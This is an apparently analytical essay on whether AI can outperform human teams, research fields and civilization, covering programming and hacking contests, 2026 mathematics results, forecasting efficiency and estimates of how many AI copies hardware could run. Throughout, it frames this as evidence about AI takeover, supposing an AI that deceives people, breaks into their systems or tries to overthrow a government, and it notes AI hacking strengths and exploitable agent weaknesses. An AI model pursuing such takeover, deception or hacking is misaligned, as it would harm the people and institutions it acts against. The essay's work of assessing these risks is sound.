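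So the AI beat the pool as well as each member, which is more than it had to do to show that it outperforms individuals. This result doesn't quite settle how the AI would do against a team of 12. Each finalist had to divide seven hours among five problems, but a team could have had four people work on problem C together for the whole day. Laughlin's results suggest that arguing over a problem sometimes helps.

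The other big result of 2026 came from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA took the test during the contest, before the problems became public. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, ahead of the top human at 498.27. Like the students, it had two five-hour sessions with three problems each, no internet access and a limit of 50 submissions per problem.

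The NVIDIA system used far more computing power than an individual contestant, running on up to 760 of the company's high-end chips. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote up to 200 candidate programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the scores to guide the next round. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 candidates, ran them on test cases it had generated, and submitted the ten most promising. In total, it wrote up to 1,800 candidates per problem.

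The team formula also applies to the AI's repeated attempts. On the 2025 problems, the smaller of the two models that Ficek and colleagues trained averaged 291 points with a single attempt. Keeping the best result on each part of each problem across 200 attempts raised that to 461. The larger model went from 304 to 505. A headline such as "AI beats top student" leaves out most of this. The comparison is fair for judging whether a company with a data center can outscore the best student, but not for judging whether one copy of the model is a better programmer. The researchers make the same distinction and say that theirs is not an equal-resource comparison.

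The IOI result is also weaker evidence than the AtCoder one. The run was unofficial, and nobody from the olympiad supervised it. The researchers later ran a more general version of the system five times on the same problems, and its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The average, 521.72, beats the best student's score, but the lowest is about three points below it. The IOI is also a contest for teenagers, whereas the AtCoder finalists plausibly include the best programmer alive.

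### Contests against teams of three

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in Baku, 139 university teams, each with three members sharing one computer, had five hours to solve 12 problems. A problem counted as solved only if the team's program passed every hidden test.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. The system was a group of models, in which GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the other. It competed in an official AI track with the same time limit and judging as the students. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat (2025), OpenAI said its first answer was correct for 11 of the problems and that the hardest took nine submissions.

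A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, which would have put it second. Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code to test it, and then revised their work based on all the attempts. Within half an hour they had solved Problem C, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts, which no university team solved. The system failed on two problems that students solved. The contest's organizers confirmed that the solutions were correct but did not check how the system worked.

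These results are the best evidence so far that AI can outperform human teams, but they cover only very small teams on five-hour problems. In Ngo's notation, OpenAI's system was something like a (5 hours, 3)-AGI for programming puzzles. No human team solved Problem C, so the combined solutions of all 139 teams were again no better than the best team's, and the AI beat them by one problem. That margin is much narrower than the margin at AtCoder a year later.

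Sharing one computer probably weakened the human teams, because only one member could type at a time, while the AI systems could write and test many programs at once. Three programmers with a computer each would be harder to beat, and three professionals would be harder still.

There is no newer result because the 2026 finals have been postponed. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as November 15 to 20, but ICPC now lists April 4 to 9, 2027. Meanwhile, cheaper systems have been catching up on the old problems. Ficek and colleagues' larger model solved an average of 9.6 of the 12 Baku problems after the event, and nine had been enough for a gold medal.

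### Hacking contests, and who was on the AI's side

Hacking is more relevant to takeover than programming puzzles are, and several contests have compared AI with human hackers. Most are capture-the-flag contests, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden strings of text (the flags).

The largest comparison was NeuroGrid, which the training company Hack The Box ran over 72 hours in November 2025. It had 36 challenges. At least one attempt came from 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, the AI side's lead shrank steadily as the comparison narrowed to stronger teams:

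| Teams compared | AI solve rate relative to human solve rate |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Between them, the AI teams solved all but three. Humans were therefore still ahead when the best teams are compared, although the first row alone would suggest that AI had far surpassed human hackers. The comparison between the best teams matters more for judging whether AI could overpower its strongest opponents.

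The best human team won, but this may partly reflect the larger number of human teams. There were 958 human teams and 120 AI teams, and the best of a larger group tends to be more exceptional. Among the top 5%, AI teams solved more challenges on average than human teams and were about four times as fast on the ones they solved.

The 3.2 figure also depends on how it was calculated. Hack The Box divided the AI solve rate by the human one for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. If 40% of both AI and human teams solved an easy challenge, while 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solved a hard one, the ratios would be 1 and 5. Their average would be 3, although the AI teams would have solved only about 10% more challenges overall. When Hack The Box compared average solve rates among teams that had completed at least one challenge, AI teams averaged 27% and human teams 16%, a ratio of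 1.7.

Hack The Box describes its AI teams as having a human in the loop, and its title calls them "AI-augmented", but the human's role seems to have varied. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), the fifth-place AI entrant, reports solving nothing by hand. 0ca launched the agents and encouraged them to try something else when they gave up. The agents captured 38 of the 45 flags. That is close to autonomous, although noticing that an agent has quit too early takes some judgment that the agent lacks. The people on other AI teams may have done much more. NeuroGrid therefore can't show what AI does alone, and its 1.69 is best read as the lead of AI with an unknown amount of human help. Hack The Box also doesn't explain how it made sure that 958 "human-only" teams used no AI.

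A smaller study separates the two sides better. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 24-hour contest at a university with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 human participants, 41 had an AI assistant, and autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place overall, for $96.32 in fees. Its score is somewhat inflated because it was the best of 12 configurations.

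As the contest went on, teams handed more of the work to the assistant. Tang and colleagues conclude that the human players had often become the bottleneck because they described the problem badly or left out context. An agent that wrote its own instructions avoided this. Grace's suggestion that people with good tools could keep up with AI agents holds only if they can use the tools well. Most of these students could not, although one team still beat every agent.

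Clean comparisons between people and AI may be getting rarer. In Hack The Box's 2026 event, Project Nightfall, 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent (Help Net Security, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 2026). Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025. Nobody can tell how much the agents contributed to that increase, because the challenges, the entrants and their preparation had also changed. Unless organizers reserve a division for people without AI, such contests will soon measure only how well people and AI work together.

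### Open-ended work

Unlike puzzles, most paid work has no correct answer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the next-best models it listed.

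The 41.3% is closer to parity than it looks. Assuming impartial judges, an AI whose work was exactly as good as the professionals' would score at least 50%, because it would win or tie at least half the time. But the index compares AI only with the freelancer who did each project, who may not be the best in the field. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show how AI compares with an agency of 50 people.

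Research is even harder to score, and results there are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But collecting ideas from 28 people is not the same as running a 28-person laboratory, where researchers change their plans in response to each other's failed experiments. The bad behaviors were also measurable, so the agents could check whether each attempt had helped.

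Where no such check exists, AI does much worse. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a test of research judgment in which the task is to pick the proposal experts preferred from each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time (about 55 pairs), against an estimated 77% for humans. Someone flipping a coin would do that well about 4% of the time, so even the best model's ability is in some doubt. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

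These results suggest that AI is strongest where it can try many things and quickly find out which one worked. In the team formula, the large benefit of making 200 attempts almost disappears without a way to identify the successful one. Organizations face the same problem, but they deal with it in ways that contests rarely test, such as running pilot projects, consulting customers, and keeping staff who remember past failures.

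### What contests leave out

An AI's rank against human teams can depend on how long the contest lasts. Anthropic (2025) entered its Claude models in seven hacking contests during 2025, including one that Airbnb ran for about 180 teams of up to five people from technology companies, among them some of the best corporate security teams. After an hour, Claude had solved 13 of the 30 challenges and was in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and finished 39th.

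Those models are now old, and the AtCoder system of 2026, which solved its hardest problems after hours of failed attempts, shows that AI has become more persistent. But two days is still a short time, in which the company of 10,000 chemists from the opening example would barely have ordered its materials. Much of what makes organizations strong, such as training new people and dropping failing projects, takes months to make a difference.

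Almost none of these contests has an opponent who reacts. A programming problem, for example, stays the same however many times the AI tries to solve it. The main exception in Anthropic's series was the Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams keep a network running while professional attackers try to break it. Claude came sixth of nine in the regional final, and it had an easier job than the students, who also had to defend devices such as security cameras. Claude failed completely on one server, which played a text-based animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The animation filled Claude's working memory, the system summarized that memory to free up space, and the summary left out that Claude had been trying to log in.

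No one had put the aquarium there to stop an AI, but a human adversary who learned about this weakness could have put one on every machine. People defending against a takeover would have strong reasons to look for such weaknesses, and the AI could look for theirs. Contests with fixed problems don't measure how well either side finds the other's weaknesses.

Tests can also make AI look weaker than it is. In one contest, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher was copying challenges into a chat window by hand, and it sped up greatly once it could use standard hacking software itself. In the qualifying round of the defense competition, the researchers accidentally gave it an outdated tool. A poor result therefore shows only the minimum an AI can do, and its actual ability could be much higher.

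The biggest gap in these tests is the size of the human side. A three-person ICPC team puts in 15 hours of work in total. A group of the size in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, 30,000 experts working for ten years, would put in about 600 million hours at 2,000 hours per expert per year, or 40 million times as much. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have run a contest between AI and an organized group of even a few hundred people. The 50,000 people who played against Kasparov remain one of the largest human sides in any contest of this kind, but they were badly organized and played a human rather than an AI.

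Testing an AI against a large organization would be expensive. Hiring 10,000 chemists for a year at $100,000 each would cost a billion dollars, before paying for a laboratory. A series of smaller contests would be more practical. Teams of 5, 50 and 500 could spend several months on the same new problem, using last year's AI as a tool, and compete against an AI system whose developers published its computing budget. If the AI's lead stayed the same as the teams grew, that would be real evidence that it could beat a large company. If the lead shrank, as it did at NeuroGrid when the comparison moved from all teams to the top 5%, researchers could at least estimate the team size at which people would catch up.

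## Testing AI against whole research fields and markets

An AI can't be tested directly against a whole civilization, so tests use substitutes. One is a problem that a whole research field has tried and failed to solve. Another is an estimate that pools what many people know, such as a market price. The strongest evidence comes from mathematics, where in 2026 AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including one open since 1859.

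### Open problems in mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen. Thirty-two fell in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

An older estimate gives a similar picture of the normal pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that about half of them get resolved within 100 years, half of the remainder in the next 100, and so on. At that rate, the number resolved out of 100 after $t$ years is

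$$100\left(1-2^{-t/100}\right),$$

which is about 21 over the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 and about a third of one problem in six months. Thirty-two is roughly ninety times as many. The comparison is loose, because the two lists differ and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is only a rough guide to how hard they have tried to solve it. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having AI models compare pairs of them for importance. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that a single OpenAI release in October included apparent proofs for 90 of those 500 problems. So AI has not been confined to obscure problems on either ranking. Nor has it relied mainly on finding counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes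 do by trying many cases. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The most famous problem to fall was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ is a standard smooth estimate of it, the hypothesis is equivalent to

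$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

for some constant $C$. Another way to state it is that the zeros of a particular function, the zeta function, all lie on one line, apart from some trivial ones.

AI went from failing at this problem to solving it in little more than three months. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes an attempt that did not prove the hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the error in estimating the number of primes up to $x$ is at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. For primes up to $10^{24}$, ignoring smaller factors, this allows an error of $10^{21}$, compared with $10^{12}$ under the full hypothesis.

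On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after several independently written programs had accepted it.

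AI also overturned what many experts had expected about matrix multiplication. The method students learn for multiplying two tables of numbers with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$ steps, and by 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many thought it could fall to 2 but no lower, since any method has to write out $n^2$ answers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released a method with exponent 9/4 in October and a proof in November that no method can do better.

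Several researchers soon found their own proofs of the first half of that result, the 9/4 method, and on October 27 the computer scientist Amir Shpilka published an exposition with an explicit algorithm. People were evidently capable of finding these ideas, though nobody had in 57 years of trying.

### Has AI surpassed the field?

If two students each answer 90 out of 100 exam questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, each can answer about nine of the ten questions the other got wrong. A list of open problems resembles a list of one student's wrong answers, so an AI could solve many of them without being better at mathematics overall. The pace in djbinder's count is harder to explain this way, because the count compares what happened in 2026 with what the whole field used to achieve.

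The number of failed attempts matters too. Press coverage of a solved problem rarely mentions how many others the same system tried. Three cases have a known or approximate total:

| Problems attempted | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | Slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36, fell short on 8 |
| Epoch AI's set of open problems, as of August 2026 | 50 | AI systems had solved 3 |
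| OpenAI's October 2026 release | About 4,000 | Results on 372, of which OpenAI calls 63% full solutions |

The AlphaEvolve figures come from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The count for the set of 50 comes from Understanding AI, which adds that the three solved problems were among the less interesting ones. In OpenAI's case, 63% of 372 is about 234, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of what it tried. Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs within days and repaired 14, and they consider this normal in frontier mathematics. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

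People had solved none of these problems, so a 6% success rate is more impressive here than it would be on an exam. The high failure rate still rules out the claim that AI can now solve whatever a field has left undone. That may change before long, given how soon a successful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis followed the failed one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test that should track progress better, with 68 problems chosen in advance and a fixed budget for each system.

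Some problems are open mainly because few people have tried them, while others, such as the Riemann hypothesis, have resisted many mathematicians. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians behind the AlphaEvolve study, told Quanta that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of its results with some dedicated work. An AI that beats the published record on a problem few have tried has only beaten whoever last worked on it. The 372 results in OpenAI's release presumably include both kinds of problem, so there is reason to give the famous ones more weight than the total.

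AI also needed much less effort than the field would have. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each October result very roughly between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Even $11,000 would pay a mathematician for only a month or two. The zeta function result was an exception, since OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure.

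The amount of human guidance varies widely. OpenAI says that one agent with one prompt produced almost every result in the October release. By contrast, the Riemann proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work, according to a Quanta article summarized by Torres (2026) in *No. 035*. Alpöge supplied the starting approach, and Claude did more and more of the work as the proof neared completion. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) suspects that Alpöge's success reflects both skill in using AI and better models with more computing power, but wonders how much each contributed.

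Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It did not count one solution because an author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between human and AI reasoning. This strict rule makes sense for takeover arguments, where the AI would have no sympathetic expert to point it toward the right approach. By that standard, the single-prompt results are better evidence than the Riemann proof, although the Riemann problem was harder.

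Civilization-level superiority means outdoing humanity with all its tools, including its AI. Alpöge and Claude worked together, so their proof counts as an achievement of humanity with its tools. It shows that mathematicians in 2026 can do something they could not do in 2025, mostly because of AI, but it does not show an AI beating mathematicians who have comparable AI of their own.

The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, judges that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) has begun a census of the published results it uses. This reliance on earlier work doesn't make the comparison unfair, since human mathematicians had access to the same work, and an AI attempting a takeover would too. But mathematicians write down nearly everything that matters to a proof.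 An AI would have less to build on in a field where much of the knowledge is secret or exists only in the habits of people who do the work.

Many important problems remain unsolved. In November 2026, Yam News reported that several of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award, were still open. These included P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. ProofAtlas marks 238 of its 500 problems as open and another 243 as open with some cases solved. So far, AI has greatly outpaced the old field at proving precisely stated theorems, but it has not answered all of the field's questions.

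### Estimates that nobody can correct

Most decisions can't be proved correct. A general planning an attack or an investor buying a company relies on estimates, and an AI could make better ones without solving a famous problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, on the online encyclopedia Arbital, sets a demanding standard for such estimates. An AI is *epistemically efficient* relative to a group in some domain if the group cannot predict which way the AI's estimates will err.

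Such an AI can still be wrong. If it estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in the sun, the figure will be off by some amount. But nobody in the group could say beforehand that it would be, for example, 10% too high. If someone could, they could correct for the error and have a better estimate than the AI's.

Let $a$ be the AI's estimate, $y$ the true value and $H$ everything the group knows, including $a$. Efficiency means that

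$$E[\,y-a \mid H\,]=0.$$

If the group now adjusts the estimate by some amount $d$, based on what it knows, then

$$E[(y-a-d)^2]=E[(y-a)^2]+E[d^2].$$

The last term is never negative, so adjusting the AI's estimate can't improve it on average. People would do best to accept it as it stands.

Yudkowsky compares this with the stock market. If it were obvious that a heavily traded share would rise 10% next week, traders would buy it today until the price had risen. Most investors therefore cannot tell whether the price is too high or too low, even though it will turn out to have been one or the other. Over short periods, the market for heavily traded shares is roughly efficient relative to these investors, but not relative to an executive who knows about an unannounced merger.

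An AI can score better than a group without being efficient relative to it. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an AI scores 0.080 and a crowd scores 0.090, but the average of their two forecasts scores 0.075. The crowd still has information that would improve the AI's forecasts, even though the AI scored better. A test of efficiency should therefore check whether adding human forecasts improves the AI's score, as well as whether the AI outscores the humans.

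The stock market also shows that efficiency is different from power. Its prices are better estimates than almost any trader could produce, but the market has no plan and cannot act on them. To gain power, an AI would need to turn good estimates into money, allies or weapons, and people would respond as it did so.

### Forecasters and markets as opponents

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and their pooled predictions are hard to beat. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares superforecasters with AI models on questions about future events. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model. Using a linear extrapolation, it expected AI to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December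 2025 to January 2028. AI may well have caught up by now, but it would still not have reached epistemic efficiency if combining its forecasts with the superforecasters' made them more accurate.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are harder to use as a test. The current price is public, so a model can match the market by copying it. To outperform the market, the model has to make forecasts that differ from the price and are right too often for luck to be a likely explanation. Making a profit by trading on those forecasts is stronger evidence. Other traders also have AI, so a consistent profit would show an advantage over people using AI tools, which the mathematics results cannot show. The advantage would also tend to shrink as the AI trades, because each large purchase moves the price toward the AI's own estimate.

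Pooled human forecasts can be badly wrong. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky says that, a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. One miss of nine years doesn't establish a bias, but if forecasters regularly expected AI milestones too late, anyone who noticed could do better by predicting earlier dates. People at Anthropic who knew how the work was going could probably also have made a better forecast. An AI with access to private information might therefore beat a market without reasoning any better than the traders.

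### Why success in mathematics may not bring power

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so the AI can easily find out when an attempt fails and try again. Preparing proofs for checking is also getting much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September 2026 to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer could verify, and that by November the same job took 30 hours.

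A proof also needs no laboratory, and nobody changes the problem to stop an AI from solving it. A government that discovers an AI trying to overthrow it, by contrast, will change its passwords, move its weapons and look for the computers involved. An approach that worked once may then fail because its success alerted the government.

The 2026 theorems have also given their owners little power so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some to become useful once people understand the new ideas. Maier makes the same point about the 9/4 exponent, which describes how the computation needed to multiply enormous matrices grows with their size. It won't speed up multiplication of the matrices that computers handle today.

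Yudkowsky argues, more alarmingly, that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including making better AI. This is a serious objection to treating mathematics as a special case. If he is right, how good AI becomes at a task depends largely on how quickly and cheaply someone can test the result. Many activities relevant to power are harder to test than a proof, which a computer can check, but easier than a war, which nobody can rehearse in full.

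Protein design is one of the faster cases to test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described laboratory tests of proteins designed by its general-purpose models. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11% of the designs attached to their target molecules. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ designs works is $1-0.89^n$, which passes 95% at 26 designs. A laboratory can make and test that many, so the low success rate is not a great obstacle. The AI still depends on someone with a laboratory, and a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a medicine.

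Testing medicines takes years. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021) found that only 7.9% of drugs entering human trials won approval in the United States, after an average of 10.5 years. An AI that picked only drugs that would succeed would get almost 13 times as many approvals from the same number of trials, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients recovered. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before approval. The company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* reports that the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

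Better thinking could shorten some of these delays. An AI might design a trial that needs fewer patients, or predict side effects so reliably that regulators accept its simulations as evidence. But the regulators would still have to agree, however good the predictions were. The chemistry AI from the opening example would also depend on other people if it found a better battery electrolyte. Someone has to build the plant, the local authority has to permit it, and a carmaker has to risk its reputation on the new battery. An AI could try to get around a refusal by deceiving people or breaking into their systems, but then its skill at deception or hacking would matter more than its skill at chemistry.

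Those skills don't necessarily advance together. In the month of the Riemann proof, Anthropic's best model still fell short of human freelancers on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and a year earlier the best human team at NeuroGrid had finished ahead of every AI team. A claim that AI has surpassed human civilization therefore needs to name a domain as well as a comparison class. The evidence supports the claim that AI has greatly outpaced the mathematicians of 2025 at proving precisely stated theorems, but proving theorems is almost no evidence that AI could outdo a modern state at holding on to power.

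## Whether many copies can turn one person's ability into a civilization's

An AI no more capable than a person might still match a large organization, or even a civilization, if enough copies ran at once. What the copies could achieve together depends on how many the hardware can run and how much each extra copy adds. One argument for expecting large numbers of copies to matter is that individual intelligence matters less than people tend to assume.

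### Why one brilliant mind adds so little

Grace argues that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. In the comparison of Alice, a stone-age genius, with Bob, an average modern American, part of Bob's advantage is that he inherits what Alice and everyone after her worked out. The rest comes largely from coordination, since Bob has banks, the internet and a world market, while Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes. A human-level mind with none of this gets, in Grace's phrase, a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

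Intelligence doesn't give people much of a material advantage within a single society either. Today's geniuses live roughly as other people do, and Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. An AI twice as smart as any person could at most afford more of the technology that everyone else can buy, rather than technology that was twice as good.

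The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though the famously intelligent mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. Grace allows that the project might have taken twice as much work without a few individuals, but suspects that they were mostly the people running it. On this view, someone who expects an AI slightly smarter than a person to invent better weapons than such a project could is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

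An AI that thought much faster than von Neumann might do the scientific work of the Manhattan Project alone, but it would still need the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which most of the project's workers built and operated. If the project took 100,000 people three years, it used 300,000 person-years of work, which would take a mind running at 1,000 times human speed 300 years. If only 1% of that work was scientific thinking, the mind would finish that part in three years.

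Grace also accepts that being better than one person can be enough when a field's achievements depend on a few exceptional people, or when few people are working on a problem. The mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 fit that description fairly well, but weapons programs do not.

Nate Soares gave a different answer in a short reply to the essay. Responding to the parody that replaces AI with corporations, he said that humans can't stack into superintelligent corporations, and that if they could, someone would need to give those corporations good values too. In other words, a company gets more done than a person without being much smarter, so the fact that companies haven't taken over is little evidence about what a smarter mind could do. This is a fair defense of arguments about superintelligence, but it is awkward for arguments that rely on the number of copies, because anyone who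 agrees that people don't stack has to explain why copies of a human-level AI would.

Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, which would partly explain how copies of one AI could match a civilization. If she is right, AI may be in an even stronger position than the simple argument from individual intelligence implies, and correcting that argument changes the reason for concern more than the amount of it. She still thinks an AI will produce society-sized achievements only if it is the size of a society. The obvious way to reach that size is to run a great many copies.

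### Karnofsky's estimate of the AI population

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. His argument doesn't require the AI to be a genius. He assumes that training it takes far more computing than running it, so whoever finishes training it would have enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

The estimate divides the available computing by what one copy needs. Computing comes in units of FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI). Karnofsky assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ FLOP and that each copy uses $10^{14}$ FLOP per second:

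$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}.$$

The computing power used to train the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He treats it as a starting point because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization over the internet.

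The figure of "a year each" depends on how long training took. If the developer used the $10^{30}$ FLOP over 100 days, the same chips could run nearly 1.2 billion copies at once.

Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing human-level AI will need, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that such AI arrives fairly early, around 2036. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times the report's estimate of what would be available that year. He explains on Cold Takes that the report's central assumptions would give more copies, and that his calculation isn't a literal forecast because it simplifies a method meant to set bounds.

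Critics of the estimate object that $10^{30}$ FLOP would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing is getting cheaper, but a government would probably back any project near that size, and rival governments would be watching. The critics also doubt that the developer would keep its lead for more than six months to two years, which is a short time to turn research into products that need prototypes, trials and permits.

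So many copies would also be hard to manage. If a commodity trading firm suddenly received a million new employees, someone would have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy before most of them could do anything useful. AI managers could help, but if only a few million of the hundreds of millions of copies have work to do, the rest add no strength. One critic who made this point still found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible, because a takeover might require far fewer copies.

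The estimate also assumes that a copy uses its computing about as efficiently as a person uses a brain. Many AI models now get their best results by writing out long chains of reasoning. If a model has to write 1,000 times as many words as a person would think while doing the same job, 300 million copies do the work of 300,000 people.

### What today's hardware could run

The world now has enough AI chips to try the calculation with real figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by how many Nvidia H100 processors it matches. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that about 60 very large data centers accounted for 12 million in July, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies about 44 million in all, although some of the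 12 million may belong to sites still under construction. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would bring January's 15 million to only about 27 million by July.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, one H100 has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second. At that speed, all the AI chips in the world in mid-2026, equivalent to 44 million H100s, could run 870 million copies if each copy needed $10^{14}$ FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumed. But chips that serve language models run far below their rated speed. At 10% of it, the world's chips could run 87 million copies, about a quarter as many as Karnofsky gave a single developer in 2036.

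Nobody knows whether $10^{14}$ FLOP per second is enough for a human-level AI. Epoch AI avoided the question in October 2025 by counting the tokens that a model processes. It estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks its models could already do:

1. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. From this and from the number of ChatGPT messages, the researchers estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.
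2. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
3. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A day's work would then cost 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.
4. Combining the two methods gives about 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

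The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom. The researchers also divided the same hardware by $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, a common guess for the human brain, and got only about 100,000 workers. The answer depends more on what counts as one person's work than on the number of chips, so anyone who quotes a number of copies should say which conversion they used.

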